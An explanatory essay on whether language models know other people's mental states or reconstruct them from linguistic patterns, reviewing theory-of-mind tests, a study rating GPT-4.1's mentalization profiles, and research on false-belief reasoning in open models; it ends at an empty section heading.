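# Do language models know mental states, or reconstruct them from patterns in language?

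## Statements about minds and the kinds of knowledge they might express

People now consult large language models about other people. Suppose a user describes a curt message from a friend ("I'm fine. Talk whenever.") and mentions that the two had loosely planned to speak on Sunday. The model replies, "She says she is fine, but she feels let down, because she thought you would call." This is a mentalizing statement, one that attributes a mental state to someone, often to explain or predict what that person does. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what kind of knowledge, if any, such a statement expresses when a language model writes it.

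The reply attributes a belief to the friend (she thought the call would come) and a feeling (she is let down). It also claims that her belief and the silence on Sunday together caused the feeling, and that the feeling explains a message whose literal meaning suggests the opposite. The reply could be wrong in several ways. She may never have expected a call, may have expected one but not minded much when it didn't come, or may have been typing with one hand on a bus.

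### How a model comes to write the sentence

Developers start with a very large body of text and a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual token. Suppose a line of fiction reads "He never rang. 'I'm fine,' she said, but she was", and the next word is "hurt". The penalty is about 3.9 if the network gave "hurt" a probability of 0.02, and about 0.7 if it gave it 0.5. After small adjustments over trillions of tokens, the network can continue most kinds of text plausibly.

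A plausible continuation of a text may be a poor answer to a question, so developers train the network further. Human raters compare replies, and developers use the comparisons to train the network to produce the kind of reply raters prefer, often using a second model trained to predict the ratings. Developers also give the model tasks whose results a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and reinforce the successful attempts. The finished model still produces text one token at a time. It computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, about twenty times for the sentence about the friend. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning in the same way before they answer.

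The training target at these stages is the next token, a rater's approval, or a checking program's verdict, never the friend's actual state of mind. But a network can develop many kinds of internal structure while learning to meet a target, so we can't infer that structure from the target alone.

### Theory of mind and the story of Sally and Anne

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the capacity to attribute mental states and use them to explain and predict behaviour. The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this capacity. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example in which someone is standing near a closed window and a friend remarks that it's a bit hot in here. The remark only makes sense as a request if one thinks about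 what the friend believes and wants.

Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* that "mentalization" and "mindreading" mean much the same as "theory of mind". They adopt a taxonomy from research on young children with seven categories: beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions, knowledge, percepts (what someone can see or hear) and non-literal communication. The reply about the curt message involves at least three of these. In psychiatry, "mentalization" has a somewhat broader meaning. Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues (2025), in *The Linguistic Architecture of Reflective Thought*, use it to cover emotional and relational processes as well as the intellectual task of working out what someone thinks.

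The best-known test of theory of mind is a short story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move and still thinks the marble is there. Leslie (1994), drawing on numerous studies, reports that children understand the scenario by about age four.

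A test of this form, called a false-belief task, tests whether someone can predict what another person will think or do when that person's belief no longer matches the facts. The mismatch is needed because, if Sally's belief were true, a child with no notion of belief could answer correctly by saying where the marble is. The friend's case is similar, since she expected a call and none came. To understand her correctly, the user has to keep her expectation separate from what the user knew about Sunday.

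Language models have answered questions about such stories correctly for some years. Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, all models from 2022 and 2023, on false-belief stories in 15 separate chats each, and all three performed at ceiling. Performance stayed near perfect on new stories with the same logic and different content, which were written in case the models were repeating published test items. But the GPT models did poorly after small changes, such as making the containers transparent or asking about the character who had moved the object. The 757 human participants in the control study also failed on half of the altered versions, which makes the models' failures weaker evidence that they relied on a familiar script.

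A model's statements can also be a poor guide to what it can infer. In another test, a character named Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, and the model is asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 mostly answered that the story did not make this clear. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. Their explanation is that the model had avoided committing to an answer, possibly because of measures developers take to restrain its output.

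More recent work tests models with games instead of stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an "employee" who chooses to work or shirk while an "employer" chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the player's expectations, so a player did well by anticipating how its own moves would change the opponent's. GPT-5 earned about as much as the human participants. GPT-4.1 earned significantly less, but it caught up when prompted to predict the opponent's choice before making its own. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted the depth of its reasoning and outperformed people.

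These results are stronger than a correct answer about a marble, because the player has to act on its predictions many times against an opponent that reacts. But they still come from patterns in choices, and Sohail and colleagues caution that identical choices need not come from the same inferential process. They also describe a continuing dispute over whether success on story tests reflects mentalizing or shallow heuristics. Explaining that dispute requires two notions from the philosophy of mind.

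### Aboutness and experience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* defines intentionality as the power of minds and mental states to be about things, or to represent them. The term can be misleading because it has nothing to do with acting deliberately. An intention is only one of many states that are about something; beliefs, hopes and fears are too. For example, the friend's belief that the user would call was about the user and a call, even though no call took place. If the user comes to think that the friend was expecting a call, the user has a belief about a belief, which philosophers call higher-order intentionality.

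Sentences, like mental states, are about things. John Searle and Jerry Fodor have defended, in different forms, the common view that sentences have only "derived" intentionality, meaning that they are about things because people with minds use them to express thoughts. On this view, a reader can find a model's sentence about a friend meaningful even if nothing inside the model is about the friend. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between derived and original intentionality, arguing that minds in turn owe theirs to natural selection.

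Phenomenal experience is the felt side of mental life. In *What is it like to be a bat?*, Thomas Nagel (1974) wrote that an organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism, and most philosophers still use this formula. A toothache, for example, has causes and affects what a person does, but it also hurts. Nagel thought that the reductive accounts of mind of the time failed to capture this felt side, because each was logically compatible with its absence. Ned Block later made a related distinction between a state being felt and it being available for reasoning and speech.

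Philosophers disagree about whether every mental state is about something, and pains and depressed moods are the usual hard cases. A friend's disappointment over a call that did not come is a clearer case, because it is about the call and also feels a certain way. A speaker might therefore understand what the disappointment is about without knowing how it feels, or the reverse.

### Three candidate kinds of knowledge

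Epifani and colleagues describe a language model's knowledge as formal, non-intentional and non-experiential. They call this knowledge "generative" and contrast it with the "phenomenological" knowledge that comes with lived experience. This description combines answers to three questions that can be asked separately about the sentence on the friend.

Formal knowledge is mastery of how words for mental states combine with other words, whether or not the model understands those words as being about anything. For the reply, this would mean that the model has mastered a linguistic schema, a reusable pattern, in this case "she says she is fine, but she feels..., because she thought you would...". The model fills the gaps with phrases that fit together. "Let down" goes with an expectation that someone failed to meet, while "because she thought you would forget" would need a different feeling before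 it. Similarly, a typesetter who has set chess columns for thirty years might spot a misprinted move at a glance without ever having learned that the letters stand for pieces. His knowledge of the notation is real and could be very extensive.

If the statement expressed intentional knowledge, it would report an internal state of the model that is about the friend's expectation. Such a state should affect more than this one sentence. If the model is told that the friend had known all along that the user would be on a plane on Sunday, it should drop the claim that she expected a call and look for another reason for her curtness. The state must also be capable of misrepresenting her, as it would if she expected nothing. There is dispute over both what makes an internal state about something and whether any state of a language model qualifies.

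Phenomenological knowledge, also called experiential knowledge, comes from having lived through a state. If the reply expressed this kind of knowledge, "feels let down" would draw on the speaker's own history of being let down. The speaker need not be disappointed while speaking, and could not have the friend's own disappointment, but would know what that sort of feeling is like.

A system could plausibly have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The typesetter has only the formal kind. A neurologist who has never had a migraine still has many correct beliefs about her patients' migraines, so her knowledge of them is intentional but not phenomenological. A newborn feels pain before it has words for it or, presumably, thoughts about the pain of others. And if chimpanzees attribute goals or beliefs to one another, a possibility Premack and Woodruff raised, they do so without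 knowing any words for mental states.

Not everyone accepts that these kinds of knowledge are so distinct. Some philosophers hold that only what belongs to a conscious mind can truly be about anything, which would tie intentional knowledge to experience. Others hold that the meaning of a word lies in its use. On such a view, formal mastery might gradually become intentional knowledge if it were rich enough and connected to enough other things.

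### What the human listener has to go on

No human can look into the friend's mind either. Leslie (2000) points out that nobody can see, hear or feel a mental state, and calls the question of how a child manages to attend to such states the fundamental problem of theory of mind. Philosophers study a related problem, the problem of other minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Other Minds*, a person usually knows what she herself thinks and feels without inferring it from evidence, but on the usual view she learns what others think and feel through their behaviour.

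Telepathy would not give the user direct access to the friend's disappointment. The philosopher A. J. Ayer remarked that in this respect "telepathy is no better than the telephone". If the user came to share her disappointment, the user would have a disappointment of their own and no more direct access to hers than before.

Some philosophers now disagree and argue that people perceive anger or sadness in others much as they perceive objects. That may be true when people are face to face, but it is less helpful for explaining how a user or a model interprets two short sentences on a screen, since both have to work from text. The user does have more text to draw on, and has known the writer for years.

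The user can also reason from their own case. John Stuart Mill argued that everyone comes to believe in other minds this way, because other people have bodies like ours and show the outward signs that we know feelings cause in ourselves. Critics objected that this generalises from a single instance to a conclusion that nobody could ever check. Many philosophers have since preferred an argument from best explanation, in which we attribute mental states to others because nothing else explains their behaviour as well. Robert Pargetter thought this argument had the advantage of not depending on one's own case. Andrew Melnyk replied that outward behaviour is too little evidence by itself, and that the inference works only when combined with what one knows from one's own case. If Melnyk is right, a speaker who had never felt anything would lack some of the grounds for saying that the friend feels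 let down, whereas on Pargetter's account that speaker's grounds could be as good as the user's.

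## The distinction between generative and phenomenological knowledge

Epifani and colleagues regard a language model as a speaker of this kind, one that has never felt anything. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, interview people about stories and then describe how those people think about minds. They concluded that the model does not "know" mental states but reconstructs them from linguistic schemas learned in training. They softened several claims between the December 2025 preprint and the peer-reviewed version of October 2026, *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models* (Epifani, Castigliego and colleagues, 2026), but kept this conclusion.

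### Mentalization-based treatment

The study borrows its standards from a psychotherapy for borderline personality disorder, a serious condition in which people struggle to control emotions and impulses and have an unstable self-image. *Mentalization-Based Treatment* (Bateman and Fonagy, 2013), written by the therapy's founders, traces these symptoms to frequent, temporary losses of the capacity to mentalize, or think about minds. Over 18 months of individual and group sessions, the therapist tries to restore this capacity whenever the patient loses it. When Bateman and Fonagy wrote, the evidence that the therapy works came from two randomised trials, both run by its developers.

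Therapists are supposed to adopt a "not-knowing stance". A therapist who tells a patient "You must be feeling angry" may be right, but she speaks as if she had access to a feeling the patient has not expressed, and a confused patient may accept what she says. Bateman and Fonagy recommend asking what the patient feels. If the patient doesn't answer, the therapist can offer a guess and mark it as her own ("If it were me, I would feel..."). The reason, according to *Mentalization-Based Treatment From the Patients’ Perspective*, is that mental states are opaque, both one's own and other people's. By this standard, the reply about the curt message ("she feels let down, because she thought you would call") expresses too much certainty, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

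*The Supporting Theory of Mentalization-Based Treatment* (Bateman, Fonagy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four dimensions of mentalizing. It can be automatic, as when someone adjusts to a flatmate's bad mood without thinking about it, or controlled. It can concern oneself or another person. It can be cognitive, which means naming a state and reasoning about it, or affective, which means feeling it. It can start from external signs, such as a facial expression, or from what one imagines is going on inside the person. People who mentalize well move easily along all four dimensions.

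Epifani and colleagues used these four, calling the first "implicit-explicit". They added "regulatory functions", which cover how a person modulates feelings and tolerates ambiguity, and a "synthetic profile" that combines everything. They seem to have interpreted the internal-external dimension differently, since their comments on it concern whether a profile connects a person's inner states with outside events. The original sense would have been hard to apply to a typed dialogue, which has no faces or voices.

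### The interviews and the ratings

GPT-4.1 wrote 20 stories, which psychiatrists checked and kept without changes. It then played a therapist and, in each dialogue, asked a participant questions about one of the stories. Fifteen volunteers recruited outside any clinic took part in 50 dialogues of 6 to 12 exchanges, all in Italian. After each dialogue, the model wrote a "mentalization profile" based on the participant's answers. In an invented example, the story might be about a woman whose brother misses her birthday, and the model might write that the participant readily considers what the brother was thinking but says little about how the woman felt.

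Five psychiatrists, all certified in the treatment and with more than ten years of experience, read every dialogue with its profile. They gave each profile two scores from 1 to 5 on each dimension. For "evaluative coherence" they answered the question "Is the profile consistent with your clinical evaluation of the dialogue?" For "argumentative coherence" they judged whether the model's reasoning was logical and well grounded. The two scores rose and fell together almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.97, so the psychiatrists may have been giving one overall impression twice. These are the results for evaluative coherence:

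| Dimension | Mean score (1 to 5) | Agreement among the five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit-explicit | 3.98 | 0.69 |
| Synthetic profile | 3.98 | 0.64 |
| Self-other | 3.92 | 0.60 |
| Regulatory functions | 3.88 | 0.78 |
| Cognitive-affective | 3.83 | 0.65 |
| Internal-external | 3.63 | 0.84 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations. Each is roughly the share of the variation in the averaged scores that comes from differences between profiles rather than disagreement among raters. Averaging five people's scores cancels out much of their disagreement, so the averages are more reliable than any one psychiatrist's scores. In the preprint, Epifani and colleagues had labelled the same range, 0.60 to 0.84, as the reliability of a single rater. If the later label is correct, the single-rater value is R/(5 − 4R), where R is the figure for the average of five. That gives about 0.23 to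 0.51, which is much weaker agreement.

The psychiatrists agreed most about the internal-external dimension, where the profiles also varied most in quality. They noted that the profiles tended to describe inner states and outside events side by side without connecting them.

About three quarters of all scores were 4 or 5, but it is hard to say how good that is because the psychiatrists rated no profiles by human clinicians. In *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025) discuss research that does include a human comparison, though it concerns replies to people seeking support. In one study, independent coders rated AI replies as more compassionate and effective than replies from trained crisis-line staff, whether or not they knew which were which. But people who received such replies themselves rated identical words as less attuned when they believed an AI had written them.

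Beliefs about authorship can therefore affect ratings in some settings. In the preprint, Epifani and colleagues wrote that the raters were unaware of any use of AI. In the published version, they disclosed that three of the five raters were also authors, and said only that nobody had told the raters whether people or machines had written the texts. They didn't ask the raters afterwards what they had assumed. The three who were authors very likely suspected that AI was involved, since the study was about a language model. If the crisis-line result is a guide, this may not have changed their scores much, but they also had a stake in the study's outcome.

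### Algorithmic reflectivity

Epifani and colleagues call what they found "algorithmic reflectivity" and treat it as a property of the text. They distinguish it from pseudoempathy, the impression of being understood that a user may get from a warm and coherent reply. Pseudoempathy concerns the user's relationship with the system.

But they explain the term in two ways that don't fit together well. In one passage it is a way of representing mental states "based solely on the statistical organization of language". In another it is an "output-level phenomenon", meaning that clinicians perceive the profiles as coherent and recognisable mentalizing language, with no claim about what goes on inside the model. The ratings support a claim about the output, but they can't support the word "solely", which is a claim about how the model produced it. Similarly, a teacher who sees only a correct proof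 can't tell whether the student worked it out or memorised it.

### The argument against knowledge

Epifani and colleagues do not set out their argument in steps, but their discussion contains the following premises and conclusion:

1. GPT-4.1's profiles have the linguistic form of mentalization, since trained psychiatrists find them coherent and apt.
2. The model produces this form from statistical regularities in language and nothing else.
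3. To know mental states "in the psychological sense", one must have lived through such states, with the feelings and the body that go with them.
4. A language model has no experience, no feelings and no body.
5. Therefore the model does not know mental states in the psychological sense, and only reconstructs them from learned schemas.

The ratings support premise 1, and in one respect they support a stronger claim, because the question about evaluative coherence concerns content. A psychiatrist who gives a profile a 4 is reporting that it roughly matches what she would have said about the participant. For the published version, Epifani and colleagues added a control in which they paired some dialogues with profiles from other dialogues, and the psychiatrists scored these pairs only 1 to 2. If the psychiatrists had been rewarding only fluent clinical prose, they would have scored the swapped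 profiles about as high as the real ones.

The control still doesn't establish what kind of fit the psychiatrists noticed. If the dialogue is about a brother who misses a birthday and the profile is about a quarrel with a landlord, anyone can see that they don't belong together. A system that merely copied names and events from the dialogue into a standard clinical template would pass that test. With 50 dialogues and 20 stories, many participants must have discussed the same story as someone else. Swapping profiles between two such participants would keep the events the same and change only how the participant had thought about them. Low scores for those pairs would be much better evidence that the model had picked up something about the individual.

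Epifani and colleagues also did not assess the participants' capacity to mentalize by any other method, and the psychiatrists did not write their own assessments before seeing the model's. A plausible profile might therefore have shaped the opinion the psychiatrists compared it with.

The ratings don't support premise 2. Epifani and colleagues say that their design allows no inferences about the model's internal states or about whether genuine mentalizing took place. The ratings therefore can't show whether the model represents a participant's state of mind or merely recombines phrases. The only remaining support for the premise is that the model was trained on text, and this doesn't settle what a model has built internally.

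A good result may reveal little about the process behind it, as the work of Sohail and colleagues illustrates. When GPT-4.1 caught up with people in the game of employee and employer, it predicted the opponent's choices better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, also earned more when prompted to predict first, although its predictions were worse than chance. To study the process, the researchers compared rival models of how players choose. In one, the player just learns which moves have been rewarded. In another, the player tracks what the opponent tends to do, and in a third the player also anticipates how its own moves will influence the opponent. The third fitted the human players best. Epifani and colleagues did not compare explanations of the profiles in this way.

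Closer studies of how models handle beliefs give mixed evidence. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) follows the open model Olmo 2 13b through its training. The model's accuracy on questions about the situation in a story improved before its accuracy on false-belief questions and generally stayed higher. This is consistent with the model using its grasp of events to work out who believes what, though the order might have other causes. But its answers about one character's beliefs also depended on whether the text contained verbs such as "thinks", which do not imply that what follows is true. That looks more like sensitivity to wording than inference from events.

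Premise 3 is a claim about what knowledge requires, so no rating could establish it. Epifani and colleagues rely on work about embodied simulation, the contested theory that people understand others by reusing their own bodily and emotional processes. The phrase "in the psychological sense" is also ambiguous. If it means "in the way that involves lived experience", premise 3 is true by definition, and the conclusion is only that a system without experience lacks the knowledge that comes from experience, which hardly anyone would dispute. If it means the ordinary sense, in which one person knows that another is angry, premise 3 is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

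Many readers will accept premise 4, perhaps rightly, but the study did not test it. Epifani and colleagues wrote in the abstract they submitted to the journal in January 2026 that they had observed no evidence of experiential grounding, but the published abstract omits this sentence. It is hard to say what such evidence would have looked like in a text the model was told to organise by clinical dimension.

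The psychiatrists commented informally that the profiles were emotionally flat and rather predictable. One possible reason is a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. In the preprint, Epifani and colleagues reported using a low temperature of 0.2 to make the profiles more consistent, but in the published version they say that the settings varied between phases of the interaction. Clinical reports written by people can be flat too, and without a human comparison we don't know whether these profiles were flatter.

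In people too, flat language is poor evidence that experience is missing. Bateman and Fonagy warn clinicians about patients who keep their emotions at a distance and appear to mentalize, but are using intellectual processes without any feeling. Such a patient may have been sad for years and still talk about sadness in much the same tone as GPT-4.1.

### Knowledge by inference

Epifani and colleagues' distinction between generative and phenomenological knowledge does not easily fit the psychiatrists in their own study. Suppose one of them reads a transcript and concludes that the participant avoids thinking about anger. She has never met the participant or lived through this avoidance, and she is working from the same dialogue as the model. If she is right, and for good reasons, most people would say she knows something about the participant's state of mind.

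To judge whether a participant is avoiding anger, she needs the participant's answers and some general beliefs about what such answers usually indicate. This is true even if she has been angry herself and has sometimes avoided thinking about it. That phenomenological knowledge may well help her understand what the avoidance is like, but she cannot learn from it which participants are avoiding anger. Psychiatrists also treat people with delusions or mania without having had either. Bateman and Fonagy write that their patients' pain is hard for anyone who does not share it to appreciate fully, yet they think that general mental health professionals can treat these patients after moderate additional training.

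Alternatively, one could call her knowledge generative, because she too reconstructs a state of mind from words. Reconstructing a mental state would then be compatible with knowing it. Similarly, a geologist who works out the course of a vanished river from gravel deposits knows where the river ran if her reasoning is sound.

Her conclusion about the participant is better described as inferential knowledge, which is knowledge that someone is in a certain mental state, inferred from evidence such as the person's words and behaviour. Clinical writing on mentalization already recognises this kind of knowledge. *Mentalizing in Adolescents with Borderline Personality Disorder* describes mentalizing as an imaginative activity that allows us to infer mental states. Yirmiya and Fonagy separate cognitive empathy, which is recognising and comprehending what someone feels, from affective empathy, which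 is resonating with it. They think AI can simulate cognitive empathy to a considerable extent but lacks affective empathy. "Simulate" leaves open whether the system comprehends anything, but on their account a person can at least comprehend a feeling without sharing it.

Lack of direct access to a feeling is a reason for modesty, but it doesn't follow that nobody else can know about the feeling. In describing the not-knowing stance, Bateman and Fonagy say that a therapist's representation of a feeling can never be the same as the patient's. This might seem to support Epifani and colleagues, but it is true of every therapist, including those who have been through something similar. Bateman and Fonagy add that it would be a misunderstanding of the stance for the therapist to feign ignorance. She has views about the patient's mind and should offer them as views that may be wrong.

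Experience could still matter indirectly. The psychiatrist's general beliefs about anger may rest partly on what she has noticed in herself. A system with no experience would have to get such beliefs elsewhere, most obviously from text written by people who have been angry. The distinction between generative and phenomenological knowledge does not settle how much a reader could learn from that text.

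### Two denials in one phrase

Epifani and colleagues call the model's knowledge "formal, nonintentional, nonexperiential". In its usual philosophical sense, "nonintentional" means that nothing in the model is about the states it describes. This does not follow from a lack of experience, since a neurologist who has never had a migraine can still think about migraines. The model's lack of a body and its flat emotional tone are, at most, evidence about whether it has experience. They would count against its states being about anything only if that required experience. Some philosophers hold this view, but Epifani and colleagues do not argue for it.

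They may not have noticed the gap because they use "intentional" in several ways. When they write that models have no "access to intentional states", they could mean other people's beliefs and desires. "Intentional agency", in the January abstract, sounds more like acting on purpose. "Genuine intentional experience" combines aboutness and feeling. A model might have no purposes or feelings and still contain a state that changes with a participant's beliefs and can misrepresent them.

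Epifani and colleagues describe algorithmic reflectivity as a way of representing mental states, which makes this harder to sort out. A model that represents a participant's anger has a state that is about that anger. They could avoid the contradiction by saying that the profile has only derived intentionality and represents the anger for its readers. That is a respectable position, but they would need to defend it, and psychiatrists' ratings of the finished text would not help. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether some internal state of the model varies with what a participant believes, and whether changing that state changes what the model then writes.

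## What can be learned about minds from text alone

A system that has never been angry could still learn about anger from what angry people have written. Novels, court reports and advice columns describe what people think, want and resent, and often what they do next. According to Epifani and colleagues, a language model takes linguistic schemas from such text. How much it can learn about minds this way depends on how general the schemas are, which experimenters can test by changing the stories they give the model.

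### Three readings of "schema"

A linguistic schema is a reusable pattern made of slots, a condition and a conclusion. In the story of Sally and Anne, the slots are for a person, an object and two places. The condition is that the person leaves the object in one place and is away when it is moved to the other. The conclusion is that the person still thinks the object is in the first place. If we put Sally, a marble, a basket and a box into the slots, we get the familiar answer that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. If we put in a nurse, a patient's chart and two desks, we get a story that perhaps nobody has told before.

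How a system recognises that the condition holds matters most. A system that has only memorised the text about Sally, or something very close to it, doesn't recognise the condition at all. It reproduces the ending when enough of the words match.

A surface pattern is more flexible. Its slots can be filled with new people and objects, but it is still triggered by particular words, such as those for a departure, a return and two containers, and the verb "thinks". A system that relied on it would get the story about the nurse and the chart right, because that story contains the same kinds of words.

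An abstract rule is, roughly, that people keep believing what they last saw or heard until they learn otherwise. It applies to Sally and the nurse, and also to a man who sets out for a party because nobody told him the hosts had cancelled it, even though his story has no containers or moving object.

The three readings make different predictions when someone alters the story:

| Change to the story | Memorised story | Surface pattern | Abstract rule |
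|---|---|---|---|
| New names, objects and setting | No reliable answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| The person watches the move | Old location (wrong) | Old location if the usual words remain (wrong) | New location (right) |
| The last sentence has "looks in" instead of "thinks" | May fail | Answer may change | Same answer |
| The containers are transparent | Old location (wrong) | Old location (wrong) | New location, if the system works out that the person can see inside |

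These predictions are not certain. A system that relies on surface patterns could pass every test on a finite list if the patterns were elaborate enough, and a system with the abstract rule might fail the transparent-container tests because it knows too little about glass. A system that passed every test might still lack a causal model of mind, or have no internal state that is about anyone's beliefs. Researchers need other tests to check for these.

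Next-word training could produce memorised passages, surface patterns or an abstract rule. Memorising helps when the same passage recurs many times in the training text. A surface pattern helps when certain words usually come with a certain ending, as they often do in stories about beliefs. Writers rarely mention where a woman thinks her book is if she has just put it there and nothing has happened since, but they do mention it when she is wrong. A network can therefore predict many such sentences quite well without tracking what she saw, and it needs the abstract rule mainly for passages where the events don't match what the wording usually signals.

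### Language and false beliefs in human development

People may also learn to reason about minds partly from language. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls this the language exposure hypothesis. On this view, children learn from verbs like "know" and "believe", and from conversation, that others have different mental states. Grammar may help as well. "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies" can be true even if Fred stayed at home, so a child who masters this construction can report a false belief without asserting it.

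Some of the best-known evidence comes from deaf children. Most have hearing parents who don't sign, so many get little usable language in their first years. Developmental psychologists have repeatedly found that children who begin to sign late pass false-belief tasks late, often by several years, while deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth pass at about the usual age. The delay also appears on picture versions of the task, so trouble following the question can't fully explain it.

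Deaf people in Nicaragua had no common sign language until the late 1970s, when new schools brought deaf children together and the pupils began to create one. The first pupils learned an early form of the language, and as adults they used few signs for mental states. When the psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave some of these adults a false-belief task that required little language, the adults did worse than younger signers who had learned a richer form. Over the next two years, some of the adults began to use more signs for mental states, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

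These adults had lived among other people all their lives, so social experience alone had apparently not been enough. But the group was small, and people who learn new signs usually also have more conversations, which could have helped in other ways. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) also describes a dispute over whether children under two can pass false-belief tests once experimenters remove the complex language. If they can, language may help children express or extend an ability they already have.

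The deaf children and the Nicaraguan signers had seen people search for things in the wrong place, and had presumably done so themselves. Studies of them can show that language contributes something to people with this experience, but not what language would achieve without it, because no human learns from text alone. A language model comes much closer to doing so.

### GPT-3 and 41 smaller models

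Trott, Jones and colleagues used this fact to test the hypothesis. They wrote 12 new stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In one, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket while Sean either watches or is in the kitchen. The passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the reader supplies the last word.

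Each story has 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The versions differ in Sean's presence, the final sentence, which location the text mentions first, and which it mentions last. Every passage mentions each location twice. A system that always picked the most recent location, or the most frequent one, would therefore gain nothing overall.

The researchers gave the passages to a 2022 version of GPT-3 and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the two locations. They measured the log-odds, log p(start) − log p(end), where "start" is where Sean put the book and "end" is where Anna put it. If the model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2, the log-odds are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive value counts as the answer "box", which is right if Sean was in the kitchen and wrong if he was watching.

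GPT-3's log-odds shifted with what Sean had seen, and the model was right on 74.5% of the passages. The human participants, who each read a single passage, were right 82.7% of the time. That figure covers 613 of the original 1,156 participants. Most of the others were excluded for failing a check on where the object was at the start and the end. Among all the people who named one of the two locations, including those who failed the check, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. Excluding inattentive readers is reasonable for measuring what people can do, but none of GPT-3's passages were excluded, though it got the same check questions right on only 86% of the items.

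That result came from a single model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families, using the same 192 passages and the same answers from 613 people. In 14 of the models (34%), the log-odds depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, the same as GPT-3.

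The researchers also tested whether any model's probabilities could account for the human answers. For each model, they statistically predicted each person's answer from the model's log-odds and the wording of the passage, then added whether the character had seen the move. Adding this fact improved the prediction for all 41 models, so no model's log-odds captured everything people took from it. The model that matched people best accounted for only 26% of the variation in human answers from passage to passage.

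These models learned something from text about who knows what, but less than people know. A better learner might extract more from the same text, so this gap doesn't show that the rest is missing from it. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If this trend held, a model ten times the size of the best one would roughly match people. But the trend is loose. In an additional test, Trott and colleagues ran seven larger models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, and none scored above 73.4%.

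All of these models are small by today's standards. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because companies disclose too little about how they train them for anyone to know what the models' success would show about language statistics. We can therefore conclude little about the best current models from these results. The results do show that the people learned more efficiently, since the models were trained on far more text than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime.

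### What the word "thinks" does

The wording of the last sentence affected the answers too. The models leaned towards the original location more after "Sean thinks the book is in the" than after "Sean goes to get the book from the", whatever Sean had seen. Trott and colleagues had noticed this in GPT-3, and in the study with more models they found that people do the same. The coefficient in their analysis implies that a person's odds of naming the original location were about 2.8 times as high when the sentence contained "thinks". For the median model, the factor was about 2.9.

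If Sean watched someone put a book in a basket, we would normally say that he knows it is there. Saying that he "thinks" so suggests that he could be wrong, a weak implication that linguists call an anti-presupposition. If "X thinks that P" often appears in texts where P is false or doubtful, a model can learn the association from the statistics of language, and people may well learn it the same way. Working out what Sean believes from where he was standing is a different task, because the reader has to follow the events.

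The effect of the verb "thinks" on people's responses was in the middle of the range found across the models, but what the character had seen affected people more than it affected any model. The language statistics these models learn are therefore enough to explain how people respond to the verb, but not how strongly they respond to what the character saw.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked more closely at the verb, using the same passages with 17 open models. These are the results for OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, measured at the end of its main phase of training on text:

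| What the character saw | Correct after "thinks" | Correct after "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|
| Was away during the move | 93.8% | 54.2% |
| Watched the move | 18.8% | 89.6% |

This model mostly names the original location after "thinks", even when the character has watched the object being moved. Anyone who tested it only on false beliefs, and only with "thinks", would therefore conclude that it outperforms people. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of the OLMo models and did not find the test passages there, so the model can't have memorised them. They also shifted a smaller OLMo model's answers in the expected directions by altering its internal activations.

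Still, the surface pattern doesn't explain all of these numbers. After "goes to get", the model chose the original location in 54.2% of passages when the character had been away and in 10.4% when the character had watched. A system that ignored what the character saw would have produced the same figure both times. After "thinks", the difference shrinks to 12.5 percentage points. The model apparently makes some use of what the character saw, but "thinks" largely overrides it.

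The verb had a somewhat weaker effect in models further trained to follow instructions, and a stronger one in models trained to reason step by step. Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that learned patterns interfere with the models' reasoning about beliefs, and sometimes help it, but they don't conclude that the models lack genuine reasoning of this kind. They suggest crediting a model with theory of mind only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. The adults whom Trott, Jones and colleagues tested didn't quite meet this standard either. They found the true-belief versions somewhat harder, though the difference was much smaller than in the models.

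### Transparent bags and other alterations

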